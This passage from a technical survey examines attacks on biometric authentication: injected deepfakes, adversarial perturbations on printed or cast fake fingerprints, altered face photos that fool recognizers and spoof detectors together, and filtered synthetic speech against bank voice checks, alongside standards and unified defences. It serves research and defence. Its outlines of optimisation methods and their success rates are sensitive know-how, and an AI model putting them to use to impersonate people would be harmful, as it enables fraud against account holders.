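The ISO/IEC series on presentation attacks does not cover injection attacks. CEN, the European standards committee, filled part of this gap with *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a technical specification known as CEN/TS 18099. CEN approved it provisionally in October 2024, initially for three years. By June 2026, the testing laboratory iBeta was offering tests against it, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

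An international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, is still in development. Biometric Update's report on iBeta gives 2027 as the planned publication date, and an expert quoted in the site's February 2026 article *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* expected the standard to take almost two more years. It will probably score attacks by complexity, according to the site's July 2026 article *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

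The first working draft of ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) distinguishes between an injection attack *method* and an injection attack *instrument*. The method is how the attacker replaces the captured sample, for example by using a virtual camera. The instrument is the replacement sample, such as a deepfake video. The definition of an instrument includes samples that the attacker has altered to impersonate someone, so it is broad enough to cover an image with an adversarial perturbation.

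A defence can target either the method or the instrument. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues' test targets the method. It doesn't examine the picture, so changing the pixels can't help an attacker pass it, and the perturbation is useless if the test blocks the session. A spoof detector can be used against the instrument, and the draft covers spoof detectors used this way.

### Why an injector may still need a perturbation

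Casula and colleagues' objection about stolen originals still applies here, because an impostor with a genuine recent video of the victim may not need to alter it. An injected video also lacks some of the usual evidence of a copy, such as the edge of the paper or the pattern from a screen. A detector trained only on pictures of prints and screens might not flag it.

Many impostors have only a photograph of their target, or need the face to move on request, so they may use a deepfake. The deepfake can leave its own traces, and if a spoof detector recognises them, a perturbation could hide them. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues note that other researchers have carried out white-box and black-box attacks on deepfake detectors.

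For example, suppose a camera check misses 10% of virtual cameras and a spoof detector accepts 5% of deepfakes. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of deepfakes sent through a virtual camera pass both. A perturbation that raises the spoof detector's acceptance rate to 70% would raise the share that passes both to 7%, even though it doesn't affect the camera check.

The bank's system may compress or resize the video before the detector receives it, which could weaken such an attack. Fei and colleagues found that resizing alone cut transfer success from 22% to under 7%. The perturbation would also have to work across many frames and leave the victim recognisable. Yang and colleagues tested still images, and Kurmankhojayev and colleagues tested virtual cameras without calculated perturbations, so neither study shows how well perturbed video works when sent through a virtual camera.

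The evidence is also uneven across traits. The most realistic tests of transfer involve fingerprints, but virtual cameras mainly affect remote face checks. An attacker at a protected fingerprint scanner can use a calculated change only by building it into a physical fake.

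## Do calculated changes survive on a fake fingerprint?

To turn an altered image into a fake finger, the attacker prints it and casts a soft replica from the print, then presses the replica onto the scanner. The spoof detector analyzes the scanner's new picture, not the file for which the attacker calculated the changes. Every stage changes the image a little because the printer cannot reproduce every tone, two casts from one print can differ, and the scanner's picture depends on pressure and angle.

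### What printing and recapture remove

Kurakin and colleagues measured how often calculated changes to ordinary photographs stop working after the images are printed and photographed. They printed perturbed images that had fooled a network as files, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to the same network. The *destruction rate* is the share of these images that the network then classifies correctly again. Each experiment used 102 images, either chosen at random or preselected because the network confidently misclassified the perturbed file.

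| Attack | Largest change per pixel (of 255 steps) | Destroyed, random images | Destroyed, preselected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| One gradient-sign step | 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Many small steps | 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Many small steps | 2 | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely answer | 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely answer | 2 | 82.1% | 93.1% |

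Large changes survived better than small ones, and changes made in a single crude step survived better than those from a refined calculation. Preselection helped the crude attack but hurt the refined ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the refined attacks reach high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values, which a printer and a camera do not preserve. An attacker who chooses a method by its digital success rate may therefore choose one that works poorly once printed.

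In further tests on image files, changing the brightness and contrast did little damage to the refined perturbations, while blur, noise and compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of them. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reported that changing the distance between camera and object severely disrupted most attacks.

### Calculating for many distortions at once

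Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered this objection with a method called *expectation over transformation*. The attacker chooses a range of distortions that the image might undergo, such as rotation, blur or a change of light, and looks for an altered image x′ that works on average across all of them:

maximise over x′ the average over t of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

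Here t is one distortion drawn at random from the range, and P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's preferred answer y after that distortion. The second term penalises visible differences d from the original image x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. At each step, the attacker draws a new batch of distortions, calculates the gradient through each and follows the average. Cao and colleagues' search for coloured light also averaged over distortions, but did not use gradients.

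The earlier linear detector, with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.01, shows why the method works and what its drawback is. The attacker's image again starts with a score of −1 and needs a score above 0. Suppose the signs of the weights follow no pattern, and the finger may land either exactly in place or one pixel to the side. If it lands exactly in place, an ordinary perturbation of 0.02 per pixel adds 2 to the score. If it lands one pixel to the side, each change is multiplied by the neighbouring pixel's weight, so the contributions mostly cancel and the score stays close to −1.

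To succeed in both positions, the attacker changes only the pixels whose two possible weights have the same sign, which is about half of them. A change of 0.02 now adds 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 1 in either position, just short of acceptance. A change of 0.03 adds 1.5 and gets the image accepted in both. The attack becomes more reliable but requires a larger change. Athalye and colleagues found that with real networks, too, withstanding a wider range of distortions generally required a larger perturbation.

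Athalye and colleagues tested the method with full knowledge of the target network. Across 1,000 photographs, the altered images produced the chosen wrong answer under 96.4% of random digital distortions. The researchers then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball in colour and photographed each 100 times from many sides. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59. The printer's colours were noticeably inaccurate, but the researchers did not need to measure the errors, because they had added random colour errors to the range of distortions and the optimisation found a pattern that tolerated them.

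The method is not guaranteed to work for distortions outside the chosen range. A soft replica pressed against glass is also harder to simulate than a rigid object in front of a camera, so to use the method, a forger would first need a usable model of casting and pressing.

### The fake must keep the victim's ridges

Unlike the turtle, a fake fingerprint has to match a specific individual. Strengthening the perturbation therefore risks altering the minutiae needed to match that person's template.

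Recognizers differ in how much damage to a print they can tolerate. Bozorth3, an open-source recognizer from NIST, measures the distances and angles between pairs of minutiae in one print and looks for pairs with similar measurements in the other. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *FingerFaker*, tested how many minutiae it needs. For each of 5,800 prints, they compared a random selection of the minutiae with the full set, at a threshold that accepts 0.01% of strangers. The match rate rose with the number of minutiae kept and reached 100% at 24.

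This suggests that a fake can lose some of its minutiae and still match. But the minutiae Shen and colleagues kept were in exactly the right places. Perturbation and casting can also shift minutiae or create false ones, which disrupts the distances and angles. A physical fake therefore has less room for error than the experiment implies.

The conflict grows as the detector improves. In slides for a 2023 conference, Casula and colleagues describe training a detector repeatedly on perturbed fingerprints. The attack's success rate fell quickly, and the algorithm that calculated the perturbations tended to "destroy" the fingerprints when used against the stronger detector.

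### The first perturbed fakes

In 2021, researchers at the universities of Naples and Cagliari published the first physical demonstration for fingerprints, shortly after others had shown that a recaptured face image could keep its perturbation. They used DeepFool to perturb images of fakes from the 2015 competition, made new fakes from the results and presented these to a sensor. About 28% fooled the spoof detector in a single attempt. With ten attempts, the success rate was close to 100%.

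Both figures come from a white-box attack on the detector alone. They show that a calculated change can survive on a fake and fool a known detector, but not that the fake would still match its victim. To find out how much of the effect came from printing, the researchers also reprinted the original fakes without the change. The same researchers and one more reported in a 2023 follow-up (Casula et al.) that reprinting alone did not produce effective fakes.

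### 248 fakes that the detector had caught

The later study started from 248 images of fakes that the known detector had correctly rejected. That detector had won the 2015 competition, and the recognizer that came after it was Bozorth3.

The main innovation was to confine the perturbation to the fingerprint itself. A digital attack can exploit the detector's reliance on specks in the background, but a cast cannot reproduce changes there. Casula and colleagues removed changes outside the print and binarised the image (turned it pure black and white) before and after every round of the calculation. Binarising removes the faint specks, so the gradient-based calculation can alter only the ridges and valleys.

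They tried three versions of this procedure. The basic version followed it as described. The second moved the perturbation to a different part of the print in each round, so that one damaged patch in the cast would not ruin the whole attack. The third thickened the ridges after binarising, because thin lines can break during casting. Each version ran with both DeepFool and Auto-PGD, which made six kinds of perturbed fake. No version used expectation over transformation, which would have averaged over simulated casts.

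Casula and colleagues made physical fakes only from images that had already fooled the known detector in digital form. They scanned each new fake ten times, varying the angle, the pressure and the part that touched the scanner. For comparison, they made fakes from the same originals without the perturbation, some reprinted unchanged and others binarised first.

These controls make the test of the known detector fairly convincing. With a few exceptions, the reprinted fakes scored close to zero for liveness. Binarising produced somewhat more exceptions, but most scores were still far from the threshold. Fakes from the basic version with DeepFool averaged about 40%. Since that version differs from the binarised control mainly in its perturbation, the perturbation must have survived casting in many cases. The third version had no matching control with thickened ridges but no perturbation.

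Getting past both the detector and the recognizer was much harder than getting past the detector alone. The best method, DeepFool with thickened ridges, succeeded in 2.82% of single attempts.

### What repeated attempts add

An attacker at a scanner can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

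1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Result | One attempt | Five attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known detector and recognizer, 2023 | 2.82% | 13% | 25% |
| Known detector alone, 2021 | 28% | 81% | 96% |

The last two columns are calculated rather than measured. The 96% is close to the success rate of almost 100% in the first demonstration, so those attempts behaved almost as if they were independent. Other attempts may not be, because if a fake's success depends only on how well it was cast, a bad one will fail every time.

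The number of attempts matters because systems limit it. Shen and colleagues report that manufacturers typically allow between 5 and 50, and that the failure count resets whenever the rightful user logs in. A patient attacker could therefore spread the attempts over several days.

Casula and colleagues' figures for repeated attempts look contradictory. When they counted a fake as successful if any of its ten captures passed, more than half of the fakes fooled the known detector and more than 40% passed the complete system. In another test, combining seven kinds of fake (the binarised control and the six perturbed versions) raised the success rate against the detector to 64.40%, but fewer than 7% passed the complete system. An attacker with seven kinds of fake should not do so much worse against the complete system than an attacker with one.

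Part of the explanation is probably that the combined test used one capture of each kind, which gave the attacker seven attempts with seven different fakes. The 64.40% rate does not match any whole number of the 248 original fakes, but it matches 1,597 of 2,480 trials, which is the total if each of the ten rounds of captures counted as a separate trial. A result near 7% is also plausible for seven attempts that each succeed at most 2.82% of the time, because the combined rate cannot exceed the sum of the seven individual rates, which is under 20%.

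The figure of more than 40% is harder to accept. If 2.82% of attempts succeed and each fake gets ten attempts, the average is 0.282 successes per fake, so at most 28.2% of the fakes can have succeeded even once. This limit applies to every method, because 2.82% was the best single-attempt rate. Both figures can be right only if they are percentages of different totals.

Casula and colleagues attribute one method's low single-attempt rate to how few of its images were cast. That makes sense if the rate includes uncast images as failures, and the ten-attempt rate may include only fakes that were cast. Alternatively, the 40% may be a share of the fakes that had already passed the detector, which would be a little over 20% of the total. Measured against all 248 fakes, the best method's success rate over ten attempts must lie between 2.82% and 28.2%.

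### Why did unknown systems do worse?

Casula and colleagues then tested the fakes on eight systems from the 2019 and 2021 competitions, treating them as black boxes. Four were spoof detectors alone and four were complete systems. In one of the worst results, a 2021 system's detector accepted 93.09% of the fakes made with DeepFool and thickened ridges, and the complete system accepted 37.09% as the victim. The same method had worked best against the known system, so an attacker could have picked it in advance.

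Here the unknown system accepted thirteen times as large a share as the known one, whereas attacks usually weaken when they transfer to an unknown system. Fei and colleagues' digital perturbations, for example, lost most of their effect on an unknown fingerprint detector.

The selection of the fakes partly explains this. The experiment included the 248 originals because the known detector had rejected them all. Nobody had checked whether the unknown detectors would also reject them, and a detector that accepted an original could be fooled without any perturbation.

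The scanner also differed. The unknown systems had trained on images from the scanner model that captured the new fakes, whereas the known detector had trained on images from an older model. The unfamiliar images may have made the known detector more likely to classify a print as fake. The recognizers differed as well, and a better one than Bozorth3 might match a damaged print more often. If the 2.82% includes images that were never cast, it understates how well the finished fakes performed, though this probably accounts for only part of the gap.

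None of these explanations requires the perturbation to have transferred. Showing that it did would require the same controls as the test of the known detector. Casula and colleagues instead compared the unknown systems' error rates on the new fakes with their error rates on the original competition sets, which contain different fakes. A higher error rate on the new fakes could therefore come from the perturbation, from binarising and thickening the ridges, or from printing the image a second time.

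Ferreira and Barni (2022) showed that reprinting alone may fool some models that identify the source of a printed document. Reprinting did not fool the known fingerprint detector, but that result does not show how eight other systems would respond.

The results for older kinds of detector support the same conclusion. Some of the eight used hand-chosen features instead of a deep network. The handcrafted systems from 2019 were vulnerable to every version of the attack. It isn't obvious why a perturbation calculated on a deep network would mislead them. The unfamiliar material is a more obvious explanation, since the 2019 systems had not been trained on fakes made from it. The handcrafted system from 2021, which had been trained on such fakes, was the least vulnerable of that year's systems.

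The 37.09% is still a serious result for anyone running such a system, because the fakes were physical, were presented to a real scanner, and were made without any knowledge of the target. Raising the detector's threshold would not help much, because Casula and colleagues found that many of the fakes scored as high as real fingers. But the experiment gives much stronger evidence that the whole procedure makes dangerous fakes than that the calculated changes make them dangerous. A direct test would present four versions of each fake to the same unknown system: reprinted, binarised, thickened, and thickened with a perturbation.

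### What the 2025 competition added

In their call for entries to the 2025 fingerprint competition, the University of Cagliari and its partners cited the transfer of attacks from digital images to physical fakes and asked for detectors that could withstand "adversarial presentation attacks". However, their test was purely digital, so it did not supply the missing controls.

Its results bear on the 2023 figures in two ways. First, they show how often complete systems can accept unperturbed fakes. In the competition's main test of such systems, Orrù and colleagues report that Dermalog's entry accepted 50.69% of unperturbed fakes as the victim and JIIOV's accepted 16.47%. UNIFESP's accepted only 0.22%, but it also rejected 99.69% of rightful users. The systems and fakes differed from those of 2023, and Dermalog's detector let through almost every fake in this test. Even so, a complete system's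 acceptance of 37% of fakes does not by itself show that a perturbation worked.

The second concerns transfer. Set A of the competition's fakes used the same material as the 248 fakes in the earlier study, and the organisers captured it on the same model of scanner. The surrogate was also very similar to the known detector of 2023. Yet all three competing detectors accepted fewer of these fakes after the perturbation.

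Orrù and colleagues do not describe binarising or thickening the ridges, and a digital test also skips casting. The two results would be consistent if those steps were what deceived the detectors in 2023. They would also be consistent if the 2021 system happened to share the surrogate's weaknesses and the three newer ones did not.

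## Can one attack fool the recognizer and the spoof detector together?

The 2023 fingerprint fakes had to get past both the recognizer and the spoof detector, but their makers calculated the changes against only the spoof detector. An attacker who expects to face both models can calculate the changes against both.

### One search with two goals

Let L_R be a loss that falls as the image matches the victim's template better, and L_D a loss that falls as the spoof detector becomes more confident that the image is bona fide. Starting from an image x, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

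minimise L_R(x + δ) + λ·L_D(x + δ), with no pixel changing by more than ε.

λ sets the weight of the detector's loss. At each step the attacker follows the combined gradient of the two losses, which becomes harder to do successfully when the two gradients point in conflicting directions.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the recognizer's loss falls fastest in the direction (1, 0) and the detector's in the direction (−0.6, 0.8), both with a slope of 1. A step of length 1 along (1, 0) lowers the recognizer's loss by 1 but raises the detector's by 0.6. The sum of the two directions is (0.4, 0.8), or (0.45, 0.89) when scaled to length 1, and a step of length 1 in that direction lowers each loss by about 0.45. Lowering both losses by 1 therefore takes a change more than twice as large as lowering either one alone, and that change may exceed ε.

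Unequal slopes make the problem worse. If the detector's slope were 10 and λ were 1, the sum would be (−5, 8). A step of length 1 in that direction would lower the detector's loss by almost 10 but raise the recognizer's loss by 0.53. Setting λ to 0.1 would restore the balance between the two.

Fooling the recognizer and fooling the spoof detector need not conflict, though. In an image with thousands of pixels, two unrelated directions are almost always close to a right angle, so a step halfway between them advances each goal about 0.71 times as far as a step of the same size aimed at that goal alone. How much the goals conflict in practice depends on whether the spoof detector's evidence overlaps with the features that identify a person.

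To measure how often an attack fools both models, a tester has to run every attack through both and count the ones that pass both. IAPAR is calculated this way. The separate success rates give only a range. Suppose that 80 of 100 attacks pass the detector and 30 pass the recognizer. The number that pass both could be anywhere from 10, if the recognizer matches all 20 attacks that the detector stops, to 30, if it matches none of them. It would be about 24 if passing one model were independent of passing the other.

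### A face corrected in advance

An attacker who starts from a photograph of the victim avoids most of the conflict. The recognizer already accepts the likeness, so the attacker only has to fool the spoof detector without spoiling the likeness. Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2019), in *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain*, tried this by showing altered photographs on a monitor in front of a phone camera.

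The detector checks for traces left by displaying and recapturing a picture, such as distorted colours and reflections. An attacker can remove these traces from an image file, but the monitor and the camera will add them again. The attacker therefore has to alter the image in advance to compensate for the traces they will add.

Zhang and colleagues first displayed each photograph and recaptured it with a phone of the same model as the system's. They then calculated changes to the recaptured face, averaging the detector's loss over 2,000 randomly distorted versions. This is Athalye and colleagues' expectation over transformation, applied to a case where the distortions are themselves evidence of an attack. The full problem also required the system to find a face and recognise the victim. Zhang and colleagues found that they could replace both conditions with a cap on the distortion, because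 they expected changes calculated for one task to have little effect on a model that performs another.

The system looked for a face, identified the person and only then ran the spoof detector. The researchers had trained the detector on videos from REPLAY-MOBILE, a public dataset, and on recaptures of those videos made in their laboratory. The attack used 160 images of nine people. The detector had rejected all of these images when they were redisplayed without a perturbation.

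| Perturbation | Fooled the detector as a file | Passed the whole system from the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary methods, larger changes | 77–100% | 27–42% |
| Five ordinary methods, smaller changes | 86–100% | 9–28% |
| Corrected in advance, larger changes | 100% | 82.5% |
| Corrected in advance, smaller changes | 100% | 75% |

The recognizer stopped only two of the 160 images in each corrected set, so the likeness survived. The spoof detector stopped 26 of the images with larger changes and 38 of those with smaller changes. Like Cao and colleagues' coloured-light attack, this one used a copied likeness to fool the recognizer and calculated changes to fool the spoof detector.

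Success varied between victims. With the larger changes, every picture of one person got in, while 12 of 20 pictures of another failed. Zhang and colleagues calculated that an attacker who could try three different pictures of the same victim would succeed 97% of the time on average with the larger changes and 96% with the smaller ones. Barni's lecture slides *Deep learning security and biometric-based authentication* (2021) give a range of 85% to 98% with three tries for the group's journal article on the work, *Adversarial examples for replay attacks against CNN-based face recognition with anti-spoofing capability* (2020).

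This is good evidence that the calculated perturbation made the difference, because the detector had rejected every unperturbed image. But conditions favored the attackers. They knew the detector completely, and its training pictures came from the same laboratory set-up as the attack. They also used a monitor, which probably reproduces a calculated pattern far better than a cast finger does.

### Making one person's picture match another

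The recognizer becomes an obstacle when the starting picture shows someone other than the target. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*, altered recaptured photographs of one person to match another person and to look live. They used 1,000 pairs from each of two public face-spoof datasets, OULU-NPU and CASIA-MFSD, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 10, presumably on the usual 0–255 scale.

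The method has three parts. The first adds a term to the detector's loss that pushes the image away from the typical features of spoofs, whichever detector is in use. The second adjusts for the difference in style between recaptured and live pictures before comparing their features in the recognizer. The third addresses the conflict between the two gradients by penalising their difference at randomly transformed copies of the image.

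Zhou and colleagues replaced all three in the conference version of *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025). Their new method compares the two faces at several layers of the recognizer instead of relying mainly on the final one. Against the detector, it pushes the values in intermediate layers up or down, whichever worked better in a short trial. It also reweights the two losses at every step according to how far each has fallen, much as λ did in the two-pixel example.

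The table shows the results on OULU-NPU. The attackers calculated the changes using a recognizer called MobileFace and a spoof detector called IADG. They then tested the changes on three other recognizers and another detector, AMEL.

| Attack | Unseen recognizers | IADG | AMEL | Unseen recognizer and IADG | Unseen recognizer and AMEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack on the recognizer only | 21–25% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 1.1–1.5% | 0.9–1.0% |
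| 2024 method | 41–45% | 97.0% | 60.6% | about 43% | at least 29% |
| 2025 method | 56–61% | 94.4% | 41.0% | 53–59% | 27–29% |

The table's joint rates for the 2024 method are estimates, made by removing MobileFace, the recognizer the attackers had worked on, from the preprint's averages of 56.2% with IADG and 37.2% with AMEL. Those averages evidently include MobileFace, because 56.2% is higher than the success rate against any of the three unseen recognizers. For the ordinary attack, including MobileFace reproduces the preprint's averages exactly.

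On these figures, the 2025 method improved the joint attack when the attacker had the spoof detector, but not when the detector was unknown. It fooled more recognizers but transferred less well to AMEL. For an attacker who knows neither model, the joint success rate stayed a little under 30%.

Successes against the two models were close to independent. One of the unseen recognizers, IR152, accepted 61.3% of the 2025 images, and AMEL accepted 41.0%. If the successes were independent, 25.1% of the images would have fooled both, but 29.1% did. The joint rates for the other two recognizers were also slightly higher than independence predicts.

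The evidence is mixed on whether fooling the recognizer conflicts with fooling the spoof detector. When Zhou and colleagues added the detector's loss to an ordinary attack on the recognizer, success against the detector IADG rose from 5.3% to 95.9%, while success against unseen recognizers fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. But the results depended heavily on the surrogate recognizer. Changes calculated on IR152 fooled other recognizers 48% to 85% of the time but fooled AMEL, another detector, only 18% of the time. Changes calculated on MobileFace did worse against recognizers and much better against AMEL.

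In the preprint, reducing the difference between the gradients raised the average joint success rate with AMEL from 22.6% to 37.2%. It also raised success against each recognizer by at least 13 percentage points. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the random transformations, which often help a perturbation transfer between models, rather than from reducing conflict between the gradients.

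Zhou and colleagues altered image files and did not print or display the results, so an attacker would have to bypass the camera and inject the files directly into the system. Computing the changes also requires a live picture of the victim, which the attacker could simply inject instead. This weakens the attack as a threat, and the experiments are more useful for measuring whether one small change can mislead two unknown models at once.

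A living attacker who wears a calculated pattern could fool both models in a different way, because most of what the camera records is a real face. Zhou and colleagues mention physical attacks with patches and three-dimensional shapes, but add that spoof detectors often catch images made to fool recognizers. Researchers have not reported how often either the calculated glasses or the Ghost Attack fools both models at once.

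### Synthetic speech on the telephone

Voice systems are more exposed to digital attacks than face systems, because a caller can play a computer's output straight into the line. In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, Kassis and Hengartner (2023) considered a bank that asks the caller to repeat a random phrase. A recognizer compares the voice with the customer's, a spoof detector looks for signs of synthetic speech, and a speech-to-text program checks the words.

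The attacker generates the phrase in the customer's voice with speech software, which usually satisfies the recognizer. The attacker then has to remove the signs of synthesis. Kassis and Hengartner did this with seven general changes to the sound, such as making the pauses more like those in real recordings and shifting the balance of frequencies. Only one of the seven involved optimising against a model, in this case a surrogate recognizer. The other six came from knowledge of how speech generators and spoof detectors work.

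The test used 474 recordings chosen by ear for quality. Fourteen spoof detectors accepted 2% to 4% of the recordings before the changes and 12% to 66% after. Five recognizers, including Amazon's commercial Voice ID, accepted 65% or more of the altered recordings.

Kassis and Hengartner also counted how many recordings passed each pair of recognizer and spoof detector. They published the results as success rates after three and six tries, using

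1 − (1 − 0.86p)ⁿ,

where p is the share of recordings that passed both models, n is the number of tries and 0.86 is the average success rate against two speech-to-text programs. Solving this for p gives the single-try rates in the last column below. The recognizer in each case is Voice ID, which accepted 65.3% of the altered recordings.

| Spoof detector | Passed the detector | Both, if independent | Both, from the published figures |
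|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 17.9% | 11.7% | 1.9% |
| WAV2VEC | 11.6% | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| MCG | 65.8% | 43.0% | 39.9% |
| SSNET | 61.8% | 40.4% | 47.0% |

Multiplying the separate rates would have overstated how often a recording fools both LCNN and Voice ID by about sixfold. Of the 85 recordings that fooled LCNN, only about nine also passed Voice ID. Perhaps the recordings that sounded natural enough to fool LCNN had lost too much of the customer's voice, or came from speech generators that imitate voices poorly. With SSNET, multiplying would have understated the combined rate, because the recordings that fooled it were more likely than average to pass Voice ID.

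The paper's headline figure is a success rate of up to 99% after six tries. The university's press release, *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, attributes this to some of the less sophisticated systems. At the other end, the combination of LCNN and Voice ID let in 4.9% after three tries and 9.6% after six. (The paper's text gives 8.1% after three tries as the lowest result, but its own table contains this lower one.)

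All these figures assume that tries are independent. If the attack always worked on some customers and never on others, calling again would not help. Zhang and colleagues allowed for such differences in their calculation for three tries by treating each victim separately.

The speech-to-text figure is also rough because it is based on 25 recordings. The researchers didn't test any commercial system with its own spoof detector. Voice ID had none at the time, so they paired it with published detectors. Amazon added a detector after the researchers reported their results.

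Over a real telephone connection, the altered recordings fooled WAV2VEC 6% of the time and seven other detectors 22% to 57% of the time. These rates are for the detectors alone.

### Filters that help with one check and hurt with the other

Two related attacks show more directly how the goals can conflict. In *Malafide* (2023), Panariello, Ge and colleagues calculated a filter that makes synthetic speech sound genuine to a spoof detector. A filter replaces each sample of the sound with a weighted sum of its neighbours:

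y[n] = Σ m[i]·x[n − i].

The attacker chooses the filter weights m that most raise the detector's average score over many recordings from one speech generator. The filter also works on new sentences from that generator, so the attacker can apply it during a call. Longer filters, with more weights, allow stronger attacks but distort the voice more.

Panariello and colleagues reported equal error rates. A system's equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects at the same rate, so a higher value means a weaker system. The table gives results for a filter with 257 weights, calculated with full knowledge of the detector in question.

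| Spoof detector | Alone, no filter | Alone, with filter | With recognizer, no filter | With recognizer and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.71% | 9.73% | 1.23% | 11.21% |
| RawNet2 | 3.29% | 21.46% | 2.62% | 6.96% |
| Self-supervised | 1.01% | 6.81% | 1.46% | 1.57% |

The self-supervised detector uses a network trained beforehand on a large amount of speech. The filter made this detector much weaker on its own but barely affected the combined system. Panariello and colleagues think that fooling the detector takes more distortion, which spoils the imitation of the victim's voice. WAV2VEC, the detector that best resisted Kassis and Hengartner's changes, is built on the same kind of network. The combined rates also count strangers who did not try to imitate anyone, so they are not the share of attacks that succeeded.

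The filters did not always transfer to other detectors. A filter calculated on AASIST raised RawNet2's error rate to as much as 23.9%, but those calculated on the self-supervised detector made AASIST more accurate than it was with no filter.

In *Malacopula*, Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024) aimed a filter at the recognizer instead. It raises the signal to several powers, filters each power and adds the results, which lets it alter the voice in ways a simple filter cannot. For each victim and speech generator, the attacker chooses the weights that bring the recognizer's features for the fake closest to those for the victim's real voice. The researchers calculated the filters on one recognizer, selected the best with a second and tested them on a third. The filters made fakes more successful against all three.

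The same filter made 11 of the 13 kinds of synthetic speech easier for AASIST to detect, and the other two only marginally harder. The filter had not been designed to fool AASIST. It also lowered the speech's typical scores on an automatic measure of quality from 3–4 to 1–2. Todisco and colleagues caution that their recordings came from controlled conditions, and that on a noisy line the distortion might pass for background noise.

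The organisers of ASVspoof, a series of public competitions in detecting fake speech, included both filters, Malafide and Malacopula, in the fifth edition. According to Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, seven of the 16 attacks in the final test used one or both, and the attack labelled A30 applied both to the same speech. Stacking two filters is cruder than calculating the distortion against both models together, because the distortion that helps against one model can undo the effect on the other.

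Even the attacks without filters were partly aimed at both models. The people who built the speech generators could test their fakes on surrogate recognizers and spoof detectors, then adjust the generators. In earlier editions, the organisers had checked only that the fakes fooled a recognizer. The attacks significantly weakened the organisers' baseline systems, but many of the 54 participants' entries did substantially better than those baselines. Malacopula also made A25, the attack that had been least effective against the organisers' recognizer, more threatening.

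One of the competition's two tracks judged complete systems, with a cost that can be written as

1.58 × (share of rightful speakers rejected) + 0.16 × (share of strangers accepted) + 0.84 × (share of fakes accepted).

An entry that rejected 2% of rightful speakers and accepted 1% of strangers and 10% of fakes would score about 0.12, mostly because of the fakes. A fake adds to the last term only if the whole system accepts it, so the measure captures fakes that fool both the recognizer and the spoof detector, whether or not the two fail independently.

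That track assumed that the attacker feeds the fake directly into a telephone line. The attack is harder when the fake is played through a loudspeaker into a microphone. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, conclude that calculated perturbations work well for attackers with full access to the model but often fail once the sound travels through the air. Researchers are still looking for attacks that need less access. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025), for example, presents a black-box attack on voice recognizers and spoof detectors together.

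## Can one defence stop both kinds of attack?

An attacker can combine spoofing and adversarial perturbation in one image, so a bank would like one defence that covers both. It could train its spoof detector to recognise images that were perturbed to fool another model, usually the recogniser. It could also train the detector to give the right answer even when the perturbation was designed to fool the detector itself. Most research on shared defences has tested the first approach.

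### Attacks with little in common

A spoof detector can recognise a printed photo by its distorted colours, a replay by the ripples that appear when a camera photographs a screen, and a mask by its edges. An adversarial perturbation may leave none of these traces and make only small changes that depend on the model the attacker used. A two-class detector must label all of these "attack", although they may have nothing in common except that they are not bona fide.

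In *Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2021) measured how much this matters. Their GrandFake dataset contains 13 kinds of spoof, six kinds of adversarial face and six kinds of digital manipulation, such as face swaps. They set published detectors, each designed for one of these categories, to reject 0.2% of bona fide images and tested them on all three. They then retrained the detectors on all 25 types. The table shows the percentage of attacks detected before and after retraining.

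| Detector | Designed for | Adversarial faces | Digital manipulations | Spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceGuard | Adversarial faces | 99.91 → 99.86 | 22.28 → 41.56 | 0.58 → 4.35 |
| FFD | Digital manipulations | 9.49 → 76.06 | 94.57 → 91.32 | 1.25 → 87.43 |
| SSRFCN | Spoofs | 0.25 → 8.23 | 0.76 → 27.67 | 93.19 → 89.19 |
| UniFAD | All three | 92.56 | 97.21 | 98.76 |

Before retraining, the spoof detector missed almost every adversarial face, and the adversarial detector missed almost every spoof. Retraining the spoof detector on everything helped little with adversarial faces and cost it four percentage points on spoofs. FFD learned far more from the same images, so the design of the detector also matters. (FFD's overall detection rate after retraining, 68.25%, is lower than its rate in any single category, so the paper's figures for it are not fully consistent.)

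To build their own detector, UniFAD, Deb and colleagues trained an ordinary network on all 25 attack types and used its features to sort them into four groups of similar attacks. UniFAD's early layers process every image, and then each of four branches detects one group. UniFAD detected 94.73% of all attacks, compared with 63.89% for a single network without branches. When the types were grouped at random, the detection rate was about 54%, which was worse than with no groups. The sorting put some adversarial faces in with digital manipulations, and Deb and colleagues suggest this is because similar generative networks had produced both. The branch that specialised in spoofs did not directly help detect digital attacks.

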